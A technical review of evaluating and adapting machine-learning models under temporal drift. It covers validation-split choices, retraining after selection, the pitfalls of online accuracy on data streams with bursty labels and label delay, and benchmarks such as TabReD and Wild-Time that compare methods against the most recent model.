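Part of any gain may come from catching up to the latest period rather than from extrapolating beyond it. In the example with one coefficient, 0.2 of the forecast 0.438 only moves the pooled anchor to the latest period's level. Giving recent data more weight could do the same, but Shah and Burghardt don't compare NOMADD with a model that does so.

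### When the assumptions fail

DDG-DA assumes that future shifts will follow the pattern of past ones, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If the effect of the shop's discounts has always reversed every six months, a generator may learn to give more weight to data from the opposite phase when a reversal is due. If a bad phase then lasts a year, the generator will overweight the wrong data for up to six months. In the worst case, the model has a slope of 1 and an error of 4, whereas equal weights on the last two years would give an error of 1 or less.

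ADAPT assumes that future models will resemble mixtures of past and current ones, and that the mix of patients will stay the same. In the example with a current coefficient of 5, ADAPT produced 4. If the coefficient keeps rising to 6, ADAPT's squared error is 4 and the current-year model's is 1. Xiong and colleagues accept that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would call for other measures. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when a widely used sepsis algorithm produced more alerts, which probably disrupted care.

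NOMADD assumes that the parameters of fitted models will keep moving in the same direction. Shah and Burghardt say that no method of this kind can anticipate an abrupt change. If the coefficient that rose from 0.8 to 1.2 returns to 1.0, the unchanged anchor is exactly right and any upward adjustment makes it worse. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the fitted trends overshot the later values, and NOMADD lowered the small neural network's AUC from 0.787 to 0.729, even though it could have left the anchor unchanged.

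Madaan and colleagues found no method that was consistently better than the most recent model, and they conclude that the main task is to identify reasonable assumptions about how the data change. Past data provide only a limited test of such assumptions. Some of the periods in Shah and Burghardt's datasets have only a few dozen rows. With only three validation periods, a method that guessed the direction of drift at random would be right in all three one time in eight.

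## Whether recent data should be trained on or held back

All of these methods need labelled data for choosing settings, and the newest data are usually the best both for this and for training. But the same example can't reliably be used for both, because a model can do well on an example simply by having fitted it during training. The adaptive rolling window sets how far back a validation set should reach, but doesn't remove this conflict.

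Holding back a near-future validation window has two drawbacks. One is training lag, the time between the last training example and the first test example. The other is what Cai and Ye (2025) call validation bias in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*. The validation examples are closer in time to the training data than the test examples are, so the validation score reflects less drift than the model will face in use.

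Suppose the company choosing between classifiers A and B holds back the latest six months of data for validation, then uses the winner for the next six months. Over the validation window, A averages 79.25% and B 77%, so the company chooses A. But the model is already six months old when the company starts using it, and over the following six months A averages 67.75% and B 71%. Training lag has lowered A's average by 11.5 points and B's by 6, and validation bias has led to the wrong choice. If the company retrained A on all its data before using it, A would average 79.25% again and be the right choice.

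### Testing on later data

Much of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each example is a row of a table. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from earlier tabular benchmarks. They judged that 53 might contain drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered test. Their own benchmark has eight datasets, four from the competition site Kaggle and four from a large technology company. The tasks include predicting house prices, loan defaults, restaurant cooking times and the weather. Each dataset is split by time, with the training data first, then the validation data, then the test data.

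TabReD compared three time-ordered splits of each dataset with three shuffled splits of the same size to see how much the order matters. XGBoost's lead over neural networks was often smaller on the time-ordered splits. TabR, a network that predicts from the most similar training examples, beat a plain neural network on cooking times and insurance quotes when the splits were shuffled, but was slightly worse on both in the benchmark's main results, which use time-ordered splits. Across all eight datasets in those results, TabR had an average rank of 6.0, compared with 5.0 for the plain network and 2.9 for XGBoost (lower is better).

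Methods like TabR may suffer because the old examples they look up no longer resemble the new ones. Drift may not fully explain the changed rankings, however, which *TabReD* attributes partly to its richer data. Its datasets have a median of 261 columns, several times more than in earlier benchmarks.

On the flight-delay data in *Aeolus* (2025), seven models averaged an AUC 0.057 higher with a random split than with a time-ordered one. These comparisons don't settle how to choose the validation data, because the random splits shuffled the training, validation and test data together.

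### Changing only the validation data

Cai and Ye kept TabReD's later test data and changed only how the earlier data were divided between training and validation. A random division beat the time-ordered one by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods, measured as the relative increase in AUC or decrease in error. Every method improved on average, by 0.73% to 4.30%.

This is surprising, since a random validation set contains no later data at all. But a random division also allows the model to train on most of the newest examples. To separate the two effects, Cai and Ye tested three methods with four further splits. The columns below show the order of the blocks, not their length:

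| Split | Oldest data | Middle | Newest data | After the cutoff | Average gain over (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Train | Unused | Validate | Test | 0.59% |
| (b) | Unused | Train | Validate | Test | 2.21% |
| (c) | Train | Validate | Unused | Test | – |
| (d) | Validate | Train | Unused | Test | 1.30% |

Three comparisons matter:

- **Less training lag.** Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the same validation data, gained 1.62% (from (a) to (b)).
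- **Less validation bias.** Moving the validation data further from the training data, so that the gap was more like the one before the test period, gained 0.59% (from (c) to (a)). This also made the validation data more recent, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes helped.
- **Validating on the past.** Using the oldest data for validation instead of the newest, with the same training data, cost 0.91% (from (b) to (d)).

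Validating on older data hurt performance less than training on newer data helped, so Cai and Ye propose validating on the oldest data and training on everything else, up to the cutoff. Across the 11 methods, this split improved on TabReD's by 2.18%, practically the same gain as the random split.

It was also more stable than the random split. The standard deviation across runs was 17% higher on average than with TabReD's split, while the random split raised it by 154%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the random split, because Cai and Ye shuffled the data in three different ways and included the differences between shuffles in its standard deviation. Even so, someone who shuffles only once can't tell whether the shuffle was lucky. The average also depends heavily on boosted trees, whose scores barely varied under TabReD's split. The random split raised the standard deviation by 616%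 for LightGBM but by only 1.8% for a plain neural network.

The benefit of training on the newest data varies widely between datasets. In Cai and Ye's scores for each dataset, Russian house prices account for about three-quarters of the 1.62% average gain from reducing training lag. Ecom Offers, where the task is to predict whether shoppers will redeem an offer, accounts for nearly all the rest. On the weather data, newer training data raised the error by about 0.8%. The proposed split likewise improved XGBoost by 8.6% on house prices and 7.5% on Ecom Offers, but by an average of 0.04% on the other six datasets.

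### When the past can stand in for the future

Validating on past data relies on drift being uniform, meaning that the difference between two periods' distributions depends only on the time between them. Cai and Ye measured these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average features of two samples. Periods separated by the same interval tended to differ by similar amounts, though the differences also followed yearly and weekly cycles. If data from three months ago differ from this month's data as much as data from three months ahead will, the older data can test whether a model copes with a shift of that size.

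Old data can't test whether a model copes with a shift in the right direction. Suppose that the slope of a relation rises by 0.1 every month. It averages 0.2 in months 1 to 3, 1.4 in months 4 to 24 and 2.6 in months 25 to 27. Two models train on months 4 to 24. One gives all months equal weight and learns a slope of 1.4, and the other favours recent months and learns 1.8. Their squared errors are:

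| Model | Months 1–3 | Months 25–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (slope 1.4) | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Recent months favoured (slope 1.8) | 2.56 | 0.64 |

For the model with equal weights, validation on past data estimates the future error exactly. But it would reject the model that gives recent months more weight, although that model's future error is less than half as large as that of the equally weighted one. Old data may be suitable for deciding how complex a model should be or when to stop training, but not for choosing a decay rate or a training window, because models that stay close to the past score better on old data.

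Uneven sampling causes another problem. Cai and Ye kept the number of validation examples the same in every split, so in a dataset with few early records, a validation set taken from the beginning covers a longer stretch of time than one taken from the end. The gap between training and validation then differs from the gap between training and use. House prices and Ecom Offers had the most uneven sampling and were among the datasets where validating on the past worked worst. Ecom Offers alone accounts for more than half of the average loss of 0.91%. Drift itself can also be uneven, for example after a sudden change in a company's prices or customers.

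*Beyond IID* (2026) distinguishes forecasting a time series from predicting separate records that happen to arrive in the future, and argues that only some tasks allow a model to be trained on later data and validated on earlier data. For example, if a model predicts each day's sales from the previous day's, each row's label is an input in the next row. A model trained on later rows has therefore already seen some of the answers in its validation set.

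Cai and Ye also gave their models the date as an input, encoded as sine and cosine waves with an optional linear trend. Combined with their split, this improved a plain neural network by 1.31%, but two stronger networks by only 0.30% and 0.01%. Giving the three networks the date as a single number made them slightly worse. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) reports that its method for handling drift is generally competitive under both Cai and Ye's split and a random one, and notes that there is no standard way to split such data.

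### Random validation with more data

Validating on randomly held-out data from the training period looks worse when the training set is very large. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the number of training examples from 10,000 to about ten million on eight datasets, seven of which had time-ordered tests. At each size, they chose settings and stopping points using either held-out data from the training period or data from the later validation period. The choice made little difference with small training sets. From about one million examples, neural networks chosen on training-period data sometimes got worse on the later test data as the training set grew, even while their scores on the training-period held-out data kept improving. This effect was clearest for weather, flight delays and cooking times, and was weaker for LightGBM. When models were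 chosen on later data, test performance generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew.

Model size helps explain the difference. In a separate experiment with 95,700 neural networks, the advantage of larger networks on in-period data grew with the amount of training data. On later data, networks with about 100,000 parameters usually did as well as much larger ones. In-period validation can therefore lead a user with many training examples to choose a network that is larger than necessary and fits the past too closely.

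These results don't contradict Cai and Ye's. Cai and Ye's datasets had at most about 424,000 examples, below the size at which the problem appeared. More importantly, the 2026 experiments used the same training data for both kinds of validation, so random validation couldn't free recent examples for training. Random validation can therefore reduce training lag when a dataset is small, but still lead to the wrong choice of model when it is large.

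### Retraining after selection

A user can get both benefits by using the newest data twice. *CVTT* (2022) describes a procedure for recommender systems in which the user chooses settings on a held-back validation period, retrains with them on the training and validation data combined, and tests on the next period. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) is a recent example of the practice. Retraining removes the training lag that the validation window causes. It also reduces validation bias, because the final model predicts the period just after its training data, as the earlier model did during validation.

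Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, tested retraining on systems that predict the next item a user will choose. The table gives the results of one such system on two datasets, Amazon reviews of beauty products and the shopping data Diginetica. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct item appears near the top of the first ten suggestions:

| Data held back for validation | Beauty, before and after retraining | Diginetica, before and after retraining |
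|---|---|---|
| The latest period | 0.022 → 0.040 | 0.149 → 0.160 |
| A random group of users | 0.040 → 0.040 | 0.159 → 0.158 |
| Each user's last item before the test period | 0.036 → 0.039 | 0.147 → 0.129 |

On the beauty data, holding back the latest period for validation was by far the worst option without retraining, but as good as any other with retraining. Retraining made little difference after validation on a random group of users, because the first model had already trained on other users' recent choices. Retraining can also reduce performance, as it did by 12% on Diginetica after validation on each user's last item.

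Gusak and colleagues also checked whether validation scores ranked models in the same order as test scores. Over eight datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.79 for validation on the latest period, 0.75 for each user's last item and 0.74 for a random group of users. Validating on the latest period was therefore slightly better for choosing models. The ranking of settings also stayed similar after retraining, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 when the validation data were the latest period or a random group of users. Settings chosen before retraining will therefore usually, but not always, be the right ones afterwards.

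The validation data are no longer a fair test of the retrained model, since it has now trained on them. Its settings were also chosen using a smaller and older training set. With neural networks, users often stop training when the validation error is lowest, but the best stopping point may change once the validation data are added. If the error was lowest after 20 passes through 21 months of data, 20 passes through 24 months would mean about 14% more updates.

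Neither TabReD's main experiments nor Cai and Ye's include retraining. Cai and Ye's split therefore gained 2.18% over models that never trained on the newest data, and retraining those models might have achieved much of that gain. A direct comparison would show whether validating on the past has any advantage when retraining is possible.

How many recent examples to hold back is also unsettled, according to Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko. They tested validation sets of 5,000 to 40,000 examples on three datasets, after restricting the training data to periods that differed more from the test period. One training set, for example, contained only flights from March to December 2020, while the test flights were from 2024. For a neural network that used the validation examples to choose its settings, 5,000 worked about as well as 40,000. TabPFN, which received the examples as part of its input,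 kept improving as it received more of them, but got worse as the amount of older data grew. For an ordinary neural network, these results suggest holding back a modest number of recent examples and training on the rest.

### Validating on the next increment

When new data keep arriving, examples used to validate one version of a model can train the next. Peleška and Šír (2026), in *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, did this for 12 tasks from four databases of linked tables. At each step, they trained a network on data up to a certain date and kept the checkpoint, or saved state, that scored best on the next increment. That increment then became available for training the next version.

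No data are lost for good, but each version is one increment behind when its validation ends. The increments lasted six days for online advertising, two and a half years for clinical trials and about five years for motor racing. A delay of six days may be harmless, but few users would want to leave out the latest five years. On 10 of the 12 tasks, networks trained up to later dates clearly did better on the benchmark's final periods. Some of this improvement may come from the larger training sets rather than the shorter lag.

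Peleška and Šír also compared training each version from scratch with continuing from the previous one. Continuing usually did as well or better, but many of the published scores come from the same increments that they used to choose the checkpoints. Those scores are likely too high, and a fair estimate requires testing each chosen checkpoint on the next increment.

### A timeline with 24 months of data

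Suppose that a company has labelled data for months 1 to 24 and will use a model in months 25 to 27. With a validation set of about three months' data, its main options are:

| Method | Training data, final model | Validation data | Distance from training data in validation | Distance from training data in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back the newest data | Months 1–21 | Months 22–24 | 1–3 months ahead | 4–6 months ahead |
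| Shuffle | Seven-eighths of all months | One-eighth of all months | Same period | 1–3 months ahead |
| Hold back the oldest data | Months 4–24 | Months 1–3 | 1–3 months back | 1–3 months ahead |
| Hold back the newest data, then retrain | Months 1–24 | Months 22–24 | 1–3 months ahead | 1–3 months ahead |

Only the last method validates a model on data as far ahead of its training data as the data it will later be used on. If classifiers A and B lost accuracy as in the earlier example, holding back the newest data without retraining would still select A, the right choice, but A's accuracy would average 76.4% in months 25 to 27 instead of 82.1%. A company that can't afford to retrain could hold back only month 24, which would shorten the lag to one month but make the validation score depend on a single month. It could also try to forecast each model's later score from its past scores.

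The company can test all four methods on past data before relying on one. It would treat months 1 to 21 as the available data and months 22 to 24 as the future. For the last method, it would train on months 1 to 18, validate on months 19 to 21, retrain on months 1 to 21 and test on months 22 to 24. After comparing the test scores, it would apply the best method to all 24 months. Repeating the comparison with earlier cutoffs would show whether the same method consistently scores best.

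A yearly cycle in the data would be an argument for validating on the oldest data, because months 1 to 3 fall in the same season as months 25 to 27, while months 22 to 24 do not. Months 13 to 15 also fall in that season, but a rehearsal that tested on them would have only one year of earlier data for both training and validation.

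## Why accuracy on the next samples in a stream can mislead

When new data arrive continuously, a learner can use every batch twice, first to test the current model and then to train the next one. Researchers call this test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* traces it to work by Dawid in 1984. It is standard practice in research on data streams, as *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) notes. The usual score is online accuracy, the share of examples that the model classified correctly before training on them. After t tests, it is

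A(t) = [(t − 1) × A(t − 1) + a(t)] / t,

where a(t) is 1 if the latest prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021) used this procedure on the 39 million photos that Jain and Shenoy later used to test MuScaTeL. For each batch, in chronological order, the model predicts the photos' regions and then trains on the correct answers.

Online accuracy seems to measure only forward transfer, because the model has never seen the test examples. It also doesn't require holding back recent data, so it adds no training lag. If each batch counts as a period, online accuracy is the average of R(j−1, j), which is the 2017 formula without its baseline. *CaLLM* (2026), which adapts language models to a stream of text, calls the score before each update an unbiased measure of the system's current knowledge.

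There is also a theoretical argument for the procedure. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, point out that using a test set assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, which is false under drift. They instead add up −log p(yₜ | xₜ, all earlier examples) over the whole stream. This sum is the length of the message needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the inputs, using the model's predictions to compress them. A method that learns from fewer examples produces a shorter message, and the calculation doesn't require a fixed distribution.

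Online accuracy on this stream can mislead because it measures only how well a model predicts photos from the next quarter of an hour. The stream has 39 million photos spread over ten years, or about 10,700 a day, so a batch of 128 covers about 17 minutes.

### A classifier that never sees the photos

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested how much of this score a model can get without looking at the images. Their blind classifier predicts the most common label among the last K examples. They ran it on the photo stream and on a stream of landmark pictures with 10,788 classes, which *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023) introduced. The best K was 10 for photos and 1 for landmarks.

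They also built a network to overfit recent data, called OverAdapt. It takes a network pretrained on Instagram pictures, keeps everything fixed except the last layer, and trains that layer only on the latest examples. For comparison, they trained whole networks on either the latest examples or a random sample of all past ones:

| Method | Online accuracy, landmarks | Online accuracy, photos |
|---|---|---|
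| Random guessing | 0.01% | 2% |
| Blind classifier | 50% | 17% |
| OverAdapt | 82% | 27% |
| Whole network, latest examples | 78% | 24% |
| Whole network, random past examples | 34% | 14% |

(Guessing uniformly among more than 700 regions would be right about 0.14% of the time, so the 2% for photos probably comes from guesses that favour common regions.)

On held-out pictures from earlier in the stream, OverAdapt scored only 5% for landmarks and 1% for photos. Its pretrained features gave it an advantage over the published methods, which started from a network trained on the smaller ImageNet collection. The networks in the last two rows differ only in which examples they trained on, so comparing them avoids this problem. Training on the latest examples more than doubled online accuracy on landmarks, but the network scored only 7% on earlier examples. The network trained on random past examples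 did worse than a classifier that didn't use the images.

This happens because one person often uploads many pictures of the same place in a row. If one picture shows the Eiffel Tower, the next is likely to show it too, and a model that has just trained on the first can get the second right by repeating the label. Repeating the last label is right half of the time on the landmark stream, so an average run of identical labels is two pictures long. On the photo stream, Bornschein and colleagues found that it is right 12% of the time, which implies an average run of 1.14 photos. Many people were probably uploading at once, so their photos were mixed together. This would explain why the blind classifier did better there when it used the last ten labels.

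Cai, Sener and Koltun partly guarded against the problem. According to *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022), they scored only the photos from the first new album in each batch. Several later studies, including that paper, scored every photo, so their results aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

### The same problem in older benchmarks

Researchers had already found this problem in much smaller datasets. One of the most popular, Electricity, has 45,312 records from an Australian power market, used to predict whether the price will rise or fall. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) reports that repeating the last label is right 85.33% of the time, while a learner with drift detection is right 81.23% of the time.

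Accuracy on the next samples can even make frequent forgetting look beneficial. In the experiments of *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), drift detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy. After each alarm, the classifier learned from a short stretch of data in which almost every label was the same.

One correction is the Kappa-Temporal statistic, which compares a model's accuracy p with the accuracy q of repeating the last label:

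(p − q) / (1 − q).

For the learner on Electricity this gives (0.8123 − 0.8533) / (1 − 0.8533) ≈ −0.28, so it did worse than repeating the previous label. But q is the same for every model, like the baseline in the 2017 formula, so the correction can't change a ranking. On the landmark stream, OverAdapt would score 0.64 and the network trained on random past examples −0.32. The more common Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement based on how frequent each label is, but doesn't account for runs of the same label.

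### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues change the test examples instead. To measure near-future accuracy, they train the model on examples 1 to t, skip the next S examples, and test it on example t + 1 + S. With S = 0, this is online accuracy. They choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than random guessing, because a larger S would add more drift between training and testing.

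Suppose that 16 pictures of four landmarks arrive in the order AAAA BBBB CCCC DDDD, and that the blind classifier repeats the last label it has seen:

| Shift S | Pictures tested | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

With S = 0, the blind classifier is wrong only at the first B, the first C and the first D. With S = 1, it uses the first picture of each landmark to predict the third and the second to predict the fourth, so it gets two right per landmark. The smallest suitable shift is 3, where its accuracy no longer exceeds the 25% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy there is 0% rather than 25% because no landmark returns in this short sequence. Suppose another model ignores recent labels and recognises 60% of the pictures at any shift. Its online accuracy is 20 points lower than the blind classifier's,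 but its near-future accuracy is 60 points higher.

On the real streams, the blind classifier lost its advantage at a shift of S = 256 for landmarks and S = 16,384 for photos. The shift for photos is 128 batches, or about a day and a half.

### How the rankings changed

At these shifts, the networks trained on the latest examples lost about 70 points of accuracy on landmarks. Their accuracy on photos also fell sharply. Hammoud and colleagues put that fall at 20–40%, which can't mean percentage points, since the networks started at 27% and 24%. The networks trained on random past examples kept about the same accuracy as before, which put them well ahead.

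Hammoud and colleagues then compared five methods, most of which trained on random past examples. CosineFC had the best near-future accuracy when they allowed more updates, with 38% on landmarks at ten updates per batch and 16% on photos at five. It also scored 77% on earlier landmarks. CosineFC changes only how the last layer compares features with classes, and its designers intended it for ordinary continual learning rather than rapid adaptation. With one update per batch, ACM had the best near-future accuracy on landmarks, at 29%. ACM labels each new picture by looking up the two most similar stored ones, without training a network.

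Old data helped because the next picture after a burst could show any of thousands of landmarks, and a network trained only on the last few batches cannot recognise most of them. A network that trained on pictures of the Eiffel Tower a year ago can still recognise it. The tower has the same name and looks mostly the same, so there is little concept drift to make the old examples misleading.

Even on these streams, the model that remembered most didn't always have the highest near-future accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues also tried batches that were half the latest examples and half random past ones. On landmarks, this mixture matched purely random sampling in near-future accuracy. On photos, it was clearly the best of the sampling methods, although it scored only about half as high as random sampling on earlier data. Giving recent photos extra weight therefore still helped after the shift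 had removed the bursts, which fits MuScaTeL's results on the same collection.

Other researchers have taken up the criticism to a limited extent. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among the metrics for online continual learning, and *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) cites the finding that models can exploit label correlations. Yet two papers from 2026, *CaLLM* and *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, still test on the data that come next. The second reports Cohen's kappa because accuracy can be a poor guide on streams, but kappa can also mislead, since the blind classifier scores about 0.73 on the 16-picture sequence.

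### When short-term patterns are useful

Hammoud and colleagues call the label correlations spurious, but a deployed system may be able to use them. For example, if someone has just tagged ten holiday photos as taken in Rome, it is useful for an app to suggest Rome for the eleventh.

Bornschein and colleagues designed a model to exploit such patterns. It is a transformer that receives the new photo together with several hundred recent photos and their labels, and it also keeps training as the stream goes on. They measured ordinary online accuracy on the photo stream, with these results:

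| Information available to the model | Online accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recent labels, no images | 18% |
| The current photo, no recent examples | 19% |
| The current photo and recent examples | 59% |

The last two rows use image features from the same kind of fixed, pretrained network. Better features raised the last result to 70%, and a version that learned its own features from scratch reached 67%. The combined model scored far more than the other two added together, so it must do more than repeat labels. It can find a recent photo that resembles the new one and use that photo's label. Adding recent examples helped up to about 512, which is little more than an hour of uploads. At a shift of 16,384, those examples would be a day and a half old, and most of the advantage would probably disappear.

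The 59% figure is a fair estimate of the model's usefulness only if labels arrive soon enough for the model to use them. They will if users tag their own photos as they upload them, but not if paid annotators supply the labels a week later.

### When labels arrive late

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive before the next example, after a fixed or random delay, or never. Test-then-train normally assumes immediate labels. When labels are late, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) keeps each example in a queue and, once its label arrives, scores the prediction the model made when the example first appeared. Scoring a newer model's prediction instead would give credit for information the user didn't have at the time.

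Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the cost of waiting. At every step their model had to classify the newest batch, but received the labels of a batch from d steps earlier. On the photo stream, accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 batches. The losses in percentage points, compared with no delay, were:

| Delay | Photos | Landmarks |
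|---|---|---|
| 10 batches | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 50 batches | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 100 batches | 8.5 | 9.4 |

Botos and colleagues attribute the losses to drift and mention bursts of similar images as a further explanation. For the photos, the timing suggests that bursts matter more. Half of the total loss occurs within a delay of ten batches, which is about three hours, and the places people photograph can hardly have changed in that time. The results on yearbook portraits look more like real drift, because the loss grew from 5 points at a delay of ten batches to 34 points at 100 batches, which is a third of the stream.

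A learner can use the new images while it waits for their labels. Botos and colleagues' method guesses the label of each new image, then searches its stored examples for ones with that label and similar features. It trains on those instead of on the newest labelled batch. This recovered between 87% and 100% of the accuracy lost to the delay on landmarks, but only 16% to 33% on photos and almost nothing on yearbook portraits. Stored examples can replace new ones when the same landmarks return, but not when portraits include hairstyles that nobody wore before.

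Replacing the newest labelled batch with random stored examples also improved accuracy on landmarks. When labels arrive late, the newest ones come from a burst that has already ended, and training on them again makes the model overfit to that burst. Botos and colleagues tuned each method on the first 10% of the stream, so these gains don't come from tuning on future data.

Late labels also make it harder to tell how a model is doing now. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* uses the model's probabilities until the labels arrive. If the model gives a payment a 70% chance of being fraudulent and flags it, the payment counts as 0.7 of a correct alarm and 0.3 of a false one. In tests on real data, this improved estimates of recall (the share of true cases the model finds) in some settings, but only partly corrected other measures. The error depends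 on how accurate the probabilities are, and drift can make them inaccurate just when the user needs a warning. Labels also aren't always missing at random. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them, so the labelled cases aren't a fair sample of all applicants.

### Choosing the shift

For a learner that ignores unlabelled data, a label delay and a shift are the same test. On the photo stream, a delay of 128 batches and a shift of 16,384 examples leave the same gap between the last training label and the test photo. This suggests setting the shift S to match the label delay in the real application, rather than choosing it with the blind classifier. If labels take a day to arrive, the test should skip a day of data. Bursts that end within the day then can't raise the score, but patterns that last longer still can, as they would in use.

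The blind classifier can also miss correlations between labels. On a stream that alternates ABABAB, repeating the last label is never right, so the blind classifier would score 0% at S = 0, even though a model could score 100% by switching labels every time. Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that they remove only correlations between labels and that correlations between inputs are harder to isolate. They also say it is unclear why their metric should be a definitive measure of rapid adaptation.

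A larger shift brings in more drift, which is a disadvantage when measuring adaptation to current data but necessary when testing a model that will stay fixed after deployment. A day and a half is very short compared with the five years over which Jain and Shenoy tested their classifiers. If a company's labels arrive a month late and it replaces its model every six months, it should test on examples from one to seven months after the last training label.

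## Whether any method beats the most recent model

A company whose data drift can update its model whenever new labelled data arrive and use the latest version unchanged until the next one is ready. This baseline, the most recent model, requires no forecast of the drift. A method for improving forward transfer is worth the extra work only if it beats this baseline on later data, and the main benchmark studies have found no method that does so consistently.

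### The Wild-Time benchmark

When Yao and colleagues released Wild-Time in 2022, many benchmarks for changing data used artificial changes, such as transformed pictures of digits. Wild-Time has five real datasets: yearbook portraits (1930–2013), satellite images of land use (2002–2017), hospital records (2008–2019), news headlines (2012–2018) and titles of research preprints (2007–2022). The hospital records provide two tasks, predicting readmission within 15 days and predicting death in hospital. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with gradual drift and a clear drop in performance on later data, so the drops they measured are probably larger than those in a typical dataset.

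The benchmark has two protocols. The fixed protocol uses a single cutoff, such as 1970 for the portraits, and tests on everything after it. At each period, the streaming protocol tests the model on the next few periods and reports the average and worst-case scores defined earlier. The fixed protocol takes less compute, but its result depends on one date.

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, though two of them work only on images. The table shows the results with the fixed split, as accuracy in per cent except for hospital deaths, where the score is AUC:

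| Task | ERM, in-period | ERM, later | Best later score | Method with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 | SWA |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 | ERM |
| Readmissions | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 | EWC |
| Hospital deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | CORAL-T |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | mixup |
| Paper titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 | EWC |

SWA averages a network's parameters during training, EWC limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, CORAL-T makes the network's internal features similar across time windows, and mixup trains on blends of examples. Each of these four did worse than ERM on at least three other tasks. Someone who picks the winner for each task from this table is using future data, and without that knowledge ERM was as sensible a choice as any. (ERM's relative losses in the table average about 15%, less than the 20%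 that Yao and colleagues give for the benchmark as a whole.)

Yao and colleagues tuned all 13 methods by cross-validation on held-out data from the training period, so although they measured forward transfer, they didn't choose settings to improve it. Some methods might have done better with settings chosen on a validation window from the near future.

### Building a future model from past checkpoints

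Madaan and colleagues asked whether a user can improve on the most recent model by combining saved checkpoints. In each period t, they fine-tuned the previous model on that period's data alone and saved its parameters, θₜ. They then calculated new parameters from the saved ones in three ways:

- **Averaging:** α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₜθₜ, where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.
- **Downscaling:** αθₜ, with α between 0 and 1.
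- **First-order extrapolation:** θₜ + α(θₜ − θₜ₋₁), which continues the latest change.

Suppose a parameter was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in three successive months. Equal averaging gives 1.2, downscaling with α = 0.95 gives 1.33, and extrapolation with a full step (α = 1) gives 1.6. Extrapolation with a step of 0 returns the most recent model. A step of −0.5 gives 1.3, the average of the last two checkpoints, so a small negative step is a form of averaging.

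The experiments used about 60 months of news text from 2012 to 2016 and every Wild-Time dataset except the hospital records. For news, the models were two sizes of T5, a pretrained language model, with 70 million and 770 million parameters. The score was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely words or word fragments at each step. On later months, a model trained only once had a perplexity about 30% higher than a model updated monthly.

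Combining the checkpoints added little. On news text, averaging and extrapolation usually did worse than the most recent model, while downscaling did slightly better. In a version with yearly updates, the small model's perplexity on summaries over the next two years was 7.58 without changes, 7.56 with downscaling and 9.27 with extrapolation. In the second year alone, downscaling improved perplexity by about 1%, from 7.66 to 7.59.

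On Wild-Time, with the streaming protocol, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent model | 92.64 | 70.59 | 47.34 | 32.27 |
| Downscaling | 92.62 | 70.60 | 47.34 | 32.27 |
| Averaging | 87.34 | 68.84 | 41.10 | 28.57 |
| Extrapolation | 81.83 | 66.27 | 40.72 | 12.51 |
| ERM on all data so far | 92.10 | 69.37 | 42.81 | 32.76 |
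| EWC | 92.82 | 70.07 | 43.19 | 18.03 |

EWC beats the most recent model on portraits and ERM beats it on satellite images, but both leads are about as small as the variation between runs. The exact figure for extrapolation on satellite images is doubtful because the paper gives a worst-case score of 14.70, which is higher than the average, and a worst case can't be.

Averaging probably failed because the averaged model fits older data than the most recent model does. Under steady drift, an equal average of checkpoints lags as far behind the current data as a model trained on a window of data spanning the same length of time.

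Downscaling mainly affects a model's confidence. In a simple network without constant terms, multiplying all parameters by the same number between 0 and 1 shrinks every class score in the same proportion, so the predicted class stays the same but its probability becomes less extreme. Perplexity can therefore improve while accuracy doesn't, which may be why downscaling helped on news but not on Wild-Time. Madaan and colleagues also found that the parameters' overall size grew with each monthly update, which fits their explanation that the models became overconfident.

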